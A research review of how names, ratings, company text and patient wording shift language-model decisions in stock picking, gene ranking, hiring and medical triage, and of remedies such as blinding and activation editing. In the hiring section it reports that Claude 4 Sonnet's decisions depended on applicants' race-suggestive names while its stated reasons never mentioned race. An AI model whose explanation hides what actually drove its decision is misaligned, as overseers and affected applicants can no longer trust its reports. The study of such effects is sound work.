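Suppose an analyst asks a model to rank 20 companies by how good a bargain their shares are, using only a table of figures. One company's shares cost 28 times its annual earnings, its sales are falling by 4% a year, and its profit margin is 9%. The analyst runs the ranking ten times with each of three labels on that row and gets these (invented) results:

| Label on the row | Average rank |
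|---|---|
| Coca-Cola | 6th |
| Dunmore Fastener | 15th |
| Company_07 | 14th |

The figures are the same each time, so the famous name raises the company's rank by eight places. The gap between the obscure name and the code is probably random. A larger gap would suggest that the model was responding to the word "fastener", which reveals the industry. In practice, the analyst should use a company's real figures and compare its real name with a code, because a model might detect that the figures here aren't Coca-Cola's.

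Those eight places could reflect useful or outdated knowledge, and we can't tell which from the ranking alone. For example, the model may have learned that the company's sales held up in past recessions, which the table leaves out. Or it may have learned a reputation from before sales began to fall, in which case the table is the better guide.

A third possibility is that the model remembers what the shares did next. This can happen in a backtest, which replays past markets to see how a trading strategy would have performed. Wang (2026) tested for this in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* by asking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The ranking of its guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the ranking of the actual moves, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. It got the direction right 75% of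 the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25 and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

When the model starts trading with real money, useful knowledge will still help, but memory of past prices won't. A strategy that relies on that memory will therefore look better in the backtest than it really is.

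### Ranking genes and stocks with the names hidden

Cuccarese ran the gene test for four cancers. For each cancer, a scoring formula that did not use gene names picked 100 candidates. Claude then ranked the top 20 using seven numbers per gene, such as how often the gene is mutated in that cancer. It did this once with the gene names shown and once with codes in their place, in separate sessions.

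On average, the two lists shared 84% of their genes. The overlap was 90% for acute myeloid leukaemia and colorectal cancer, 80% for pancreatic cancer and 75% for glioblastoma, a brain cancer. The table shows some of the largest changes in rank.

| Gene | Cancer | Rank with name hidden | Rank with name shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTEN | Glioblastoma | 15 | 3 |
| RNF43 | Pancreatic | 20 | 6 |
| KRAS | Colorectal | 5 | 1 |
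| DPP8 | Glioblastoma | 3 | 9 |
| SCN1A | Colorectal | 2 | 11 |
| KCNH7 | Colorectal | 6 | 17 |

Cuccarese calls this fame bias, because well-known cancer genes rose when Claude saw their names, while obscure genes with strong figures fell. He doesn't claim that the blinded rankings are better, and some of the changes look sensible. KRAS already has drugs that target it. SCN1A is best known for epilepsy, so a cancer biologist might also hesitate to rank it second for colorectal cancer. PTEN's rise is harder to defend. It is a famous cancer gene because tumours often lose it, and replacing a missing protein with a drug is usually harder than blocking an active one.

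Eleven of the candidates were approved drug targets, and both versions ranked all 11 in their top 20s. Blinding therefore did no obvious harm, but the test can't show which version was better because both got a perfect score.

Cuccarese also argues that names matter most when the figures don't clearly separate the candidates. Sun and colleagues found something similar in shopping, where a description had the most influence on models that were nearly evenly split between options. The gene results only weakly support Cuccarese's argument, because they come from one run per condition, and colorectal cancer had as much overlap as leukaemia despite its weaker data.

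In a second test, Claude chose the 20 best value investments from about 500 large US companies, using figures such as price relative to earnings, growth and debt. Cuccarese ran the test with and without ticker symbols, using five random seeds. On average, showing the tickers changed seven of the 20 companies chosen.

Some of those seven would probably have changed anyway through random variation. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *When Summaries Distort Decisions* for a simpler task, in which two models read financial documents and gave a bullish, neutral or bearish view. Rereading the same document changed the view in 5.7% of cases for earnings calls and 7.0% for company filings. A top-20 list could be even less stable, since many companies sit close to the cutoff. A fair estimate of the effect of names would therefore compare the seven changes with the number of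 changes between two runs that both show the tickers.

Cuccarese points out that some companies moved consistently. The health insurers Elevance and Cigna rose in four of the five comparisons when Claude saw their tickers, and the energy company Coterra fell in three. But a stock that was equally likely to rise or fall would rise in at least four of five comparisons about 19% of the time, so about two in a dozen borderline stocks would be expected to do so by chance. Elevance isn't widely known either, so fame is not an obvious explanation. The gene test is better evidence that remembered facts affected the ranking, because it included an explicit reference to drugs that were not in the table.

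### Preferences among companies

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, looked for investment preferences by giving models evidence that cancelled out. They chose 427 well-known US stocks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro invent equal numbers of reasons to buy and sell each one. Each reason predicted a 5% rise or fall. Six other models then decided whether to buy or sell each stock, ten times per stock, with the reasons in random order. The preference score for a stock was

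$$\pi_s = \left|\frac{N_{\text{buy}} - N_{\text{sell}}}{10}\right|,$$

so a model that always made the same decision about a stock scored 1.

Llama 4 Scout's average scores ranged from 0.75 for companies selling everyday consumer goods to 0.96 for energy companies. GPT-4.1's ranged from 0.34 to 0.48. Ten flips of a fair coin would score about 0.25 on average, because they often don't split evenly, so GPT-4.1's preferences were much weaker than they look. The favoured sectors also varied by model. DeepSeek-V3 scored highest on technology and Qwen3-235B on utilities.

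DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.86 for the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 for the smallest, which means its decisions about large companies were more consistent. This fits the idea that it had learned more associations with them, good or bad. The researchers interpret the gap as a preference for large companies and suggest that models' training data included more text about them. However, the score ignores direction, so a model that always sold large companies would score the same as one that always bought them.

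The researchers then gave the models evidence against their earlier preferences. When all the evidence was contrary, nearly every decision reversed. When the prompt also included some supporting evidence, reversals became much less common, even though the contrary reasons were always in the majority. The models with the strongest initial preferences reversed least often. If each reason counts for 5%, two reasons to buy and three to sell imply a 5% loss, so buying is a mistake.

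A related test examined investment style rather than names, comparing arguments for buying stocks that had recently risen with arguments for buying ones that had fallen. All six models favoured the stocks that had fallen, though only four did so to a statistically significant degree. Most models reversed their decision less than 60% of the time, even when the opposing arguments predicted a 15% move and the supporting ones 5%. Lee and colleagues note that a model trained to reason step by step could add up the percentages, so newer models might do better on this test without being less biased on real evidence, which rarely comes with such neat numbers.

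Models tend to recommend familiar companies in response to ordinary requests for advice. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked seven models what to invest in, varying details such as the budget and the user's tolerance for risk. They measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 if a model recommends every product equally and close to 1 if it nearly always recommends the same few. The index averaged 0.95 for the money allocated to stocks. Apple and Microsoft were common favourites, and prompts meant to reduce the bias did not remove it.

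The prompts contained no company figures, so these recommendations could not contradict any. Sensible advice could also explain part of the high Gini index, since a few companies make up a large share of the stock market. But an investor who asks several assistants for a second opinion may hear the same few names again.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, describe a clearer case of a model using a name to go beyond the supplied data. They gave a model only past prices, trading volumes and numbers calculated from them. When the model could see the real ticker, it recommended buying more of SH601857, the Chinese oil company PetroChina, and called it a "defensive blue-chip", although nothing in the data showed what the company did. When the model saw the same numbers under coded tickers, it declined to trade in all 25 trials.

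### Following a false analyst rating

An analyst's rating also gives a model a ready-made opinion, this time from the prompt rather than from training. Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, collected 8,868 company reports of about 4,000 tokens each, with the analyst's bullish, neutral or bearish rating in the first sentence. Nineteen models read each report and gave their own rating. The researchers kept the analyst's rating in one version of the report, removed it in another, and replaced it with a false one in a third.

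GPT-5 agreed with the analyst 94.6% of the time when it could see the real rating and 87.4% when the rating was hidden. That increase could be reasonable, because an analyst may know things that aren't in the report. A false rating is a better test because it conflicts with the analysis that follows.

Even so, a model might agree with a false rating by coincidence. With the rating hidden, GPT-5 agreed with the real rating in 87.4% of cases from the text alone, so it could have matched a false one in at most 12.6%. When shown the false rating, GPT-5 agreed with it in 33.5% of cases, so the false rating changed at least 20.9% of its answers. The table repeats this calculation for other models.

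| Model | Matched the real rating when hidden | Matched a false rating when shown | Minimum effect of the false rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.4% | 33.5% | 21 points |
| GPT-4 | 89.5% | 48.8% | 38 points |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.5% | 35.9% | 15 points |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 60.4% | 39 points |
| Gemma 7B | 87.6% | 11.5% | none shown |

One sentence in 4,000 tokens therefore changed many decisions in most of these models, although it may have had no effect on Gemma 7B, one of the smallest.

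Hu and Zhao also compared the ratings with how the stocks later performed. The analysts were right 33% of the time, and the models did about as well when they were given the analyst's rating. Without it, GPT-5 scored 33.6% and Gemma 7B 26.7%. Removing every sentence with strongly opinionated words brought the models to between 32.5% and 37.7%, which the researchers take as evidence of more independent thinking. But 40% of the stocks were neutral by their measure, so a model that answered "neutral" every time would have been right more often than the analysts and all the models. Although the experiment shows that the models deferred to a label, it doesn't show that they made good decisions without one.

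### Trading with codes

*Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) describes BlindTrade, an automated trading system that hides company names throughout. It replaces each ticker with a code, so "AAPL" becomes "STOCK_0026", and removes company names, products and executives from news headlines. Four language-model agents score the stocks from the coded data, and other machine-learning components turn the scores into a portfolio.

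In a simulation from January to August 2025, BlindTrade returned 32%, compared with 8.5% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. It also took more risk: its largest fall from a peak was 32%, compared with 19% for the fund. The language models accounted for only part of the result. Without their scores, the system's Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, fell from 1.40 to 1.14, still above the fund's 0.64.

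Jeon and Lee checked for leaked information by randomly shuffling the system's predictions among the stocks. The small correlation between predictions and later returns disappeared, which suggests the predictions contained real information about individual stocks. However, shuffling would also destroy any advantage from remembered prices, so this test can't rule out memory. Jeon and Lee do not claim to block every leak, and Wang notes that BlindTrade hides the tickers without measuring how much the models remember.

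Zhu and colleagues compared returns with and without names, using the Chinese model Step-3.5-Flash. When the model could look up market data with tools, its median return was −2.1% with real names and dates, and −1.8% with both hidden. When it chose from a prepared table, the figures were −3.6% and −3.8%. Hiding the names changed the reasons the model gave for its trades much more than the returns.

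### Adjusting a single neuron

In *Your AI, On a Dial*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a model's preferences by changing its internal computation. At each layer, a language model computes thousands of intermediate numbers, often called neurons. They looked for one that strongly affected whether a model chose "buy" or "sell", then added a fixed amount to it throughout the model's processing. To pick the neuron, they worked out the right amounts on half of the stocks and checked them on the other half.

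The study used the same 427 stocks and balanced evidence as Lee and colleagues, but its score keeps the direction of the preference. A score of +1 means a model always buys, −1 that it always sells, and 0 that it does each equally often. The table compares the adjustment with removing the company's name and ticker, telling the model what earlier tests had found about its bias, and telling it to act as a neutral analyst.

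| Model | Unchanged | Neuron adjusted | Names removed | Told about its bias | Neutral analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.575 | −0.010 | +0.401 | +0.492 | +0.274 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +0.623 | −0.026 | +0.003 | −0.546 | −0.180 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | +0.095 | +0.010 | +0.026 | +0.673 | +0.032 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.291 | +0.856 | +0.341 |
| Mistral 24B | −0.029 | −0.029 | +0.650 | +1.000 | +0.497 |

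The score was closest to zero with the neuron adjustment in four of the five models, but the adjustment had a clear advantage only in Qwen3-8B. Gemma and Mistral were already close to neutral, so the researchers set the adjustment to zero, which left both models unchanged. For DeepSeek, the difference between adjusting the neuron and removing names is within the margin of error. In Llama 4 Scout, removing names came closest to zero. The comparison also favors the adjustment because the researchers tuned it to bring this particular score to zero, while each of the other remedies used one fixed wording.

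The prompts skewed decisions most in the models that had shown no strong tendency. The researchers told Gemma and Mistral that tests had found no such tendency in their decisions and asked them to weigh the evidence evenly. Gemma then bought 93% of the time and Mistral every time. A developer who adds such a prompt as a precaution could therefore introduce a bias.

Removing names also made Gemma and Mistral lean towards buying. The names may have pushed some decisions towards buying and others towards selling, with these effects cancelling out on average, and removing them may have made a general tendency to buy visible. The notice that the company's identity had been removed may also have affected the answers. Qwen3-8B kept most of its buying tendency without the names, so recognizing the companies can't have been the main cause of that tendency. In Llama 4 Scout, the buying tendency almost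 completely disappeared.

The neuron adjustment can't solve the problem of familiar names by itself, because it shifts the model's overall tendency to buy or sell. In one example, it changed Qwen3-8B's decisions on both JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia from buy to sell. A model that overrates one company relative to another could still do so afterwards. The right amount of adjustment also depended on the task: for Qwen3-8B, it was −11.4 in the main test and −34.4 when the model searched through earnings calls for evidence. The method also requires access to a model's internal computations. Companies that use a commercial model through its maker's service don't usually have that access.

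The adjustment has some advantages over a prompt. With it, Qwen3-8B responded to changes in the evidence about as much as before. In another test, the researchers compared the adjustment with an instruction to be pessimistic, matching the two so that they had the same effect on a short prompt. As the researchers lengthened the prompt to about 16,000 tokens, the instruction's effect weakened while the adjustment's stayed stable.

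### What codes fail to hide, and what they remove

A model may recognize a company without its name. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023), an early study of blinding, replaced company names in headlines with "Blahblahblah" but noted that related details could be just as revealing. A report of delayed 737 MAX deliveries, for example, obviously concerns Boeing.

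*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) measured how often models could identify the company in masked news from a set of candidates. Commercial models succeeded in 62% to 74% of cases, compared with 28% for guessing from how often each candidate was in the news. Zhu and colleagues gave ten models coded price data and asked for five guesses at each stock's identity. Even the best model included the right stock only 10% of the time. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because choosing from a short list is easier than naming a stock unaided, but news does seem much harder to disguise than price data.

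These figures mean a developer can't assume that removing names stops a model from recognizing companies. They don't show that blinded backtests are wrong, because a model can recognize a company without remembering its share price. Numbers can reveal identities too. Cuccarese notes that a 42% mutation rate in colorectal cancer effectively identifies KRAS, so the model may have drawn on some memory of the gene even in his blinded ranking. He suggests grouping, rescaling or omitting such figures. In the stock test, he expressed each company's figures relative to its sector.

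Removing details to prevent recognition may also remove information that the decision needs. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) points out that an announcement can look worse if it comes from a retailer facing bankruptcy. News of layoffs might mean lower costs at a healthy company and deepening trouble at a failing one, and a model given only a code can't distinguish the two. Some names are also informative in themselves. A drug name that ends in "-mab" identifies a monoclonal antibody, and a code would hide that.

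Cuccarese's rule of thumb is to blind a model whenever one would blind a human analyst doing the same job, much as some employers hide applicants' names. He advises against blinding for tasks that depend on the model's knowledge, such as summarizing research. Where both the data and the knowledge matter, an analyst can run the ranking blinded and unblinded, then examine the items that move. For KRAS, the analyst would find a single claim to check, that drugs against it already exist, and could do so easily.

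## Context and writing style in hiring and medical decisions

Some employers hide applicants' names because names have long affected who gets an interview. Economists measure this effect by sending employers pairs of applications that differ only in the name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes two such experiments in the United States. In the first, from 2004, applicants with names common among White Americans received 50% more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans. In a later one, with about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, the advantage for White-sounding names was 1.6 percentage points.

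Researchers can run the same experiment on a language model at far lower cost, and can also change the rest of the prompt to see what else affects its decisions.

### From a bare prompt to a realistic one

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) varied the names and pronouns on 111 real résumés from the information-technology sector to suggest a Black or White man or woman. They then asked a model whether to interview each applicant. The rest of each résumé stayed the same, so any gap in interview rates between groups came from the names and pronouns.

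Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. Another also ruled out favouring historically disadvantaged groups. Earlier studies had found that such instructions work, and they also worked in this bare setting, where the gaps were about 2 percentage points or less.

The researchers then made the prompt more like one a company might write by naming the employer and pasting in a description of its culture from its careers page. Meta's page, for example, lists values such as "Move fast" and "Build awesome things". The résumés and the instructions against bias stayed the same.

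With Meta's text in the prompt, Mistral Small 24B, an open-weight model, selected Black applicants for interviews at a rate 11 percentage points higher than White applicants, up from 2 points. Gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared with GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across all the tests, the largest gap was 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 points for a single combination of model, company text and instruction.

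Every gap that appeared favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. The racial gap is the reverse of the one found among human employers. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity caused the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same size when they deleted those statements. Text from General Motors and the software company Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

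Asking the three commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision removed the racial gap with Meta's text. The gap returned when the prompt added that the company had more than 200 applications for 10 interviews and wanted only the top 10%, so a developer who had tested the prompt only without that addition would have missed it.

The written reasoning didn't reveal the bias either. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet chose to interview Black and female applicants 10 to 11 points more often, and its decision on 63 résumés depended on the name and pronouns. None of its explanations mentioned race or gender. It accepted one résumé under the name "Tamika Williams" because her skills from government work were "transferable", but rejected the same résumé under the name "Todd Baker", partly because his experience was mainly in government and the military. Either explanation would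 seem reasonable to a manager who saw only one of them. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) presents a method for finding such influences in hiring, loan and university-admission decisions by looking for details that change a model's decisions but don't appear in its reasoning.

### Why a bare test can miss a bias

One possible reason is that the bare test was too easy to pass. Suppose a model scores each applicant, interviews everyone above a cutoff $c$, and adds $\delta$ points for certain names. The name changes the decision only for applicants whose score would otherwise fall just below the cutoff:

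$$\text{gap} = \text{share of applicants with a score between } c-\delta \text{ and } c.$$

If a model adds two points to an applicant's score for having a certain name, and the cutoff is so low that only 1% of applicants fall within two points below it, the name raises the pass rate by one percentage point. If the company raises the cutoff to where 10% of applicants fall in that range, the difference grows to ten percentage points, although the model's preference has not changed.

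The interview rates fit this explanation. The four open-weight models accepted 86% to 95% of applicants in the bare setting and 40% to 83% in the realistic one. Mistral's interview rate fell the most, from 87% to 40%, and its racial gap also grew the most. But Karvonen and Marks did not test this explanation, and the company text may also have changed the models' preferences.

The long prompt may also have weakened the instruction against bias, as in Park and colleagues' investment study, because a long passage about the company followed it. A third possibility is that developers have trained their models on prompts like those in published fairness tests. The bare setting copied two such tests, so a model could have learned to behave well on them without learning to ignore race in general.

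### Editing race and gender inside the model

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried changing the models' internal computation. An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes for one token at one layer. It can be thought of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where some directions correspond to concepts. The researchers looked for the directions that correspond to race and gender.

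To find the race direction $u$, they ran the model on short, artificial descriptions of people facing decisions such as a job or credit application. They averaged the activations separately for descriptions of White people and of Black people, then subtracted one average from the other. They rescaled the difference so that components that always vary a lot would not dominate it, and then set its length to 1. The value $b$ is the midpoint between the two group averages' positions along $u$.

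While the model read the real résumés, the researchers replaced each activation $v$ with

$$v' = v - \bigl(\langle v, u\rangle - b\bigr)\,u,$$

where $\langle v, u\rangle$ is the position of $v$ along the race direction. Suppose the two group averages are at 3 and −1, so the midpoint is 1. An activation at 2.5 moves down by 1.5, and one at −0.5 moves up by 1.5. Both end up at 1, and nothing changes in directions at right angles to $u$. The researchers did the same for gender, at every layer and for every token.

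Setting every activation to the same midpoint is meant to remove the difference between groups, whereas Park and colleagues' adjustment of a single neuron added the same amount for every company.

In the four open-weight models, the edit usually brought the gaps below 1 point and always below 2.5. The table shows some of the edit's drawbacks. The general-knowledge test is MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice questions.

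| Model | Interview rate before edit | Interview rate after edit | MMLU before edit | MMLU after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.7% | 32.9% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 79.6% | 79.3% | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.1% | 86.7% | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53.5% | 67.0% | 73.2% | 69.5% |

Gemma 3 12B lost the most on general knowledge, and its interview rate rose by 13.5 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute changes like this mainly to correcting bias, but that can't explain such a large rise. With a gap of 15 points, raising the lower group's rate to match the higher group's would increase the overall rate by only 7.5 points. The edit must therefore have made this model more lenient in general. In the bare setting, where there was little bias to correct, no model's interview rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

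Users of most commercial models cannot apply this method or the neuron adjustment. The study also covered only two racial groups and two genders, and it did not test whether the edited models chose better employees.

### Clues that remain in anonymized résumés

Removing an applicant's name may not hide their background. In another test, Karvonen and Marks removed identifying details and added one line saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni technology network. Models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Although the researchers had derived the edit from other texts, it greatly reduced this gap. This suggests the models were using the college as a sign of race, although a college can also suggest prestige or location.

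Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, studied more ordinary résumé details in Singapore. They generated a résumé without a name for each of 100 real job adverts, and added a short section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. For example, one applicant might speak Mandarin and belong to a robotics club, and another speak Tamil and practise classical dance. They made five versions of each résumé for each of the eight groups, and tested the resulting 4,000 résumés on 18 models.

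When asked to guess, the models identified ethnicity and gender almost perfectly. They relied mainly on languages for ethnicity and on activities and hobbies for gender.

In the first hiring test, the model compared each of these résumés with the plain version, which lacked the extra section. The most and least successful groups' win rates differed by 6.5 percentage points on average. In the second test, the model scored each résumé from 1 to 100, and those with the top score for a job made the shortlist. The gap between groups was similar, at 6.3 points. All the versions for a job had the same qualifications, but the extra details often changed the score, so the résumés reached the top score only about 30% of the time.

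Chinese men most often came first in both the direct comparisons and the shortlisting test. Indian applicants did worst in the direct comparisons, and Malay women did worst in the shortlisting test. When the models scored résumés separately, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups.

Asking models for a two- or three-sentence rationale before the decision did not reliably reduce the gap between groups, which rose to an average of 7.2 points in both tests. Some models became fairer and others less fair, and neither change was consistent enough to be statistically significant. In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, reasoning removed the gap in one setting but not in another, so relying on a written explanation as a remedy doesn't seem safe.

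Some of these details could be relevant to the job. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a robotics club may suggest technical ability, but they note that the groups ranked similarly in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. The Chinese-associated version also won most often when the résumés differed only in the languages listed. However, about three-quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so an employer there might reasonably value Mandarin even when an advert doesn't ask for it. A panel of 32 volunteers could also infer ethnicity and gender from the résumés, but they did not choose whom to hire, so the study can't show whether human recruiters would have been more consistent.

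These results make it hard to say which groups language models favour in general. American names and pronouns led models to favour women, while Singaporean hobbies and activities led them to favour men when scoring résumés separately. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that recent studies have widely found higher scores for women. But it describes one study in which ChatGPT reproduced the gendered language of job adverts in its evaluations, and suggests that which gender a model favours may depend on how the advert is worded.

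### Newer models and real applicants

The models that Karvonen and Marks tested date from 2024 and 2025. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, using 24,024 pairs of applicants for real US job postings. GPT-3.5, the oldest, favoured White-sounding names by 2.1 points. The other 13 either showed no significant gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.0 points. GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

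This is encouraging, but the prompt was fairly bare. It gave the employer's name, the job title and the location, with no text about company culture and no rule about interviewing only the best applicants. Adding these produced large gaps in models that had seemed fair. Nobody has shown that GPT-5.4 mini would behave the same way, but this test doesn't rule it out. The prompt also contained no instruction against bias, so a model can favour Black-sounding names without one.

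A small average gap can also hide many changed decisions. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two applicants in a pair different answers 3,643 times, a flip rate of 15%. The decision favored the applicant with the Black-sounding name in about 2,180 of these pairs and the one with the White-sounding name in about 1,460. Most of these differences cancelled out in the average, leaving a gap of 3 points, but individual applicants could still lose an interview because of their name.

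There is little public evidence from systems that employers use. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, because it used about 10,000 real pairs of applicants and jobs, with personal details removed. GPT-4o put 77% of Asian, 69% of White, 66% of Black and 59% of Native American applicants in its upper group. These applicants had different résumés, so the gaps could reflect differences in experience, bias or both. The researchers work for Eightfold, a recruitment-software company, and concluded that the company's product was more accurate and fairer than the language models.

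Gao and colleagues also report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, another recruitment-software company, must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. The ruling does not establish that the tools discriminated.

### Rewriting a patient's message

Medical decisions raise a similar concern, because two patients with the same illness may describe it very differently. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares how models and people respond to such differences, using 800 texts made from 200 medical cases. A model edited messages from cancer patients and health questions posted on Reddit by swapping the patient's gender, removing any mention of gender, adding hesitant words like "maybe" and "kind of", or adding expressive words like "wow" and "really". For cases from medical exams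 and dermatology, GPT-4 wrote a conversation between a doctor and a patient and then summarized it.

The researchers asked three yes-or-no questions about each text: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed a test, referral or other medical resource. Four models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, answered each question three times. The human readers were 36 medical students. Three students read each text, and no student saw two versions of the same case.

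The students recommended home care more often than the models did, by about 37% on average. Gourabathina and colleagues also concluded that changes in gender and style affected the models more than the students, because the students' answers had higher mutual information in nearly every comparison. Mutual information measures how well the answer to the original text predicts the answer to the rewritten one.

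But this measure also depends on how varied the answers are. For someone who recommends home care in a share $p$ of cases and never changes their answer when the wording changes, it equals

$$-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

That is 0.67 if $p$ is 40%, but only 0.10 if $p$ is 2%. The models almost never recommended home care and almost always recommended a test or referral, so they would have scored low even if the rewording had no effect. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that models are more sensitive than people.

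The change in format affected the students more than the models. After reading summaries, the students recommended home care over 30% more often and tests or referrals 20% less often. The summaries may have left out or played down symptoms, which would make the change in decisions understandable. They may also have been harder for people to interpret than for models.

### Deciding what is irrelevant

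An applicant's race should not affect a hiring decision, but a patient's gender can matter medically. The researchers removed cases involving pregnancy, prostate cancer and similar conditions, but gender also affects how doctors interpret some ordinary test results. A later study of this kind includes a 19-year-old woman with a haemoglobin level of 11 grams per decilitre, which is slightly low for a woman but clearly low for a man. Changing the patient's gender therefore makes the result more abnormal.

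A patient's tone can also be medically relevant. A patient who says there was "maybe" blood in their stool has given weaker evidence than one who is sure, and an anxious tone could be a symptom. A model that reacts to such differences may be using relevant information, and determining whether its reaction makes sense requires medical judgement.

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five models with ten physicians, who had 12 years' experience on average. They asked the same three questions about 6,232 versions of medical cases, of which physicians read 2,454. The correct answer was the one most of three physicians gave to the original version. The rewrites were subtle, such as changing "Should I be worried?!" to "I'm not sure if I should be worried?"

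The table's first column of figures shows each reader's accuracy on the original cases, averaged over the three questions. The next column shows how accuracy on whether the patient needed a visit changed when the patient's gender was swapped. The last shows the average change across all rewrites and questions, using only cases in which most physicians gave the same answer to both versions.

| Reader | Accuracy on original cases | Need for a visit, original / gender swapped | Change where physicians' answer stayed the same |
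|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | 94.0% / 91.7% | +0.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | 96.4% / 89.6% | −3.6 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.7% | 89.5% / 87.1% | −3.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 89.9% | 92.7% / 79.1% | −13.0 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 78.1% | 82.8% / 59.6% | −14.2 points |
| MedGemma 27B | 74.2% | 70.1% / 69.8% | −1.3 points |

The last column is the best evidence that models react to differences that shouldn't matter, because it leaves out cases where the rewrite changed most physicians' minds. Because the researchers selected those cases for the physicians' consistency, the column does not show that physicians are more consistent than models. The gender results are better for comparing the two. Swapping the patient's gender reduced accuracy on visits by 2.3 points for physicians, 6.8 for GPT-4o and 23.2 for DeepSeek. The physicians' drop may be overstated, because each physician's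 own answer helped decide which answer to the original case was correct.

Consistent answers aren't necessarily accurate. MedGemma's answers about visits barely changed when the gender changed, but they were less accurate than always giving the more common answer, which would have been right about 84% to 86% of the time. GPT-4o, by contrast, was slightly more accurate than the physicians on the original cases but lost accuracy when the wording changed.

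Changes in tone are harder to interpret. Physicians agreed with the reference answer on tests and referrals in 92.1% of original cases and 84.5% of cases with more expressive language, but the researchers changed the tone only in the cancer messages and Reddit posts, so these figures come from different sets of cases. Getting the same yes-or-no answer for two versions also doesn't prove that they are medically equivalent, because a physician might be more worried about the patient in one version but still recommend the same visit.

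*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* evaluates a consumer health assistant against another standard, published medical guidelines. Physicians used the guidelines to classify 30 scenarios into four levels of urgency, from "monitor at home" to "go to the emergency department". The researchers then varied details such as the patient's race, sex and obstacles to getting care. A test with four levels can detect changes that a yes-or-no question would miss.

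The 2026 comparison with physicians used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) adds evidence from 12 small open clinical models, with at most 24 billion parameters each. Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by about ten points when the case was retold in a patient's own voice, and the larger ones did no better. The retellings also switched from third to first person, so dialect or tone may not explain the whole drop.

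Changing the instructions barely helped these models, but rewriting the patient's account as a standard clinical description before the models answered halved the loss. Putting the account into a structured form instead left out information and made the answers less accurate. The clinical description could still cause problems if a clinician relied on it, since the medical students in the 2025 study recommended less care after reading machine-written summaries.

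## Using a model's expectations as a starting point that data can correct

Hiding names or rewriting text can remove useful knowledge along with the bias, and that loss matters most when a system has few results to learn from. So whether to show the original text depends on how often it misleads the model and whether later results can correct the mistakes.

### What meaningful names save

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) studies this with small computer games in which the player sees only part of the board. Its system, Pinductor, gives a language model a description of the game and ten recordings of earlier play. The language model then writes a world model, a program that predicts what each action will do. Pinductor compares the program's predictions with the recordings, sends the language model the mistakes to fix,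 and uses the program to plan its moves.

On a level with lava, Pinductor won 83% of its games, although it played only three per run. DreamerV3, a conventional learning system given the same recordings, was winning 39% after 1,000 games. On another level, DreamerV3 won 97% to Pinductor's 83%, so knowledge from training did not always make up for less practice.

Pinductor's rewards fell when the researchers replaced meaningful names for objects and games with less informative labels. Removing the description of the lava level cut its average reward from 0.59 to 0. A rival method lost less without the names and improved on some levels. It had access to the whole board after each game, so it had other evidence to work from. Six and colleagues suggest that neutral labels may also have removed misleading associations. With only ten runs per condition, though, some of the differences may be noise.

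Some names made no detectable difference. In a block-moving game, the model wrote an exactly correct program in 36% of 50 attempts when the data types in its code template had their original names, and in 55% of 20 attempts when they had generic ones, but the margins of error overlap. Replacing the game's description with a neutral sentence did much more damage, and only one of ten attempts produced a correct program.

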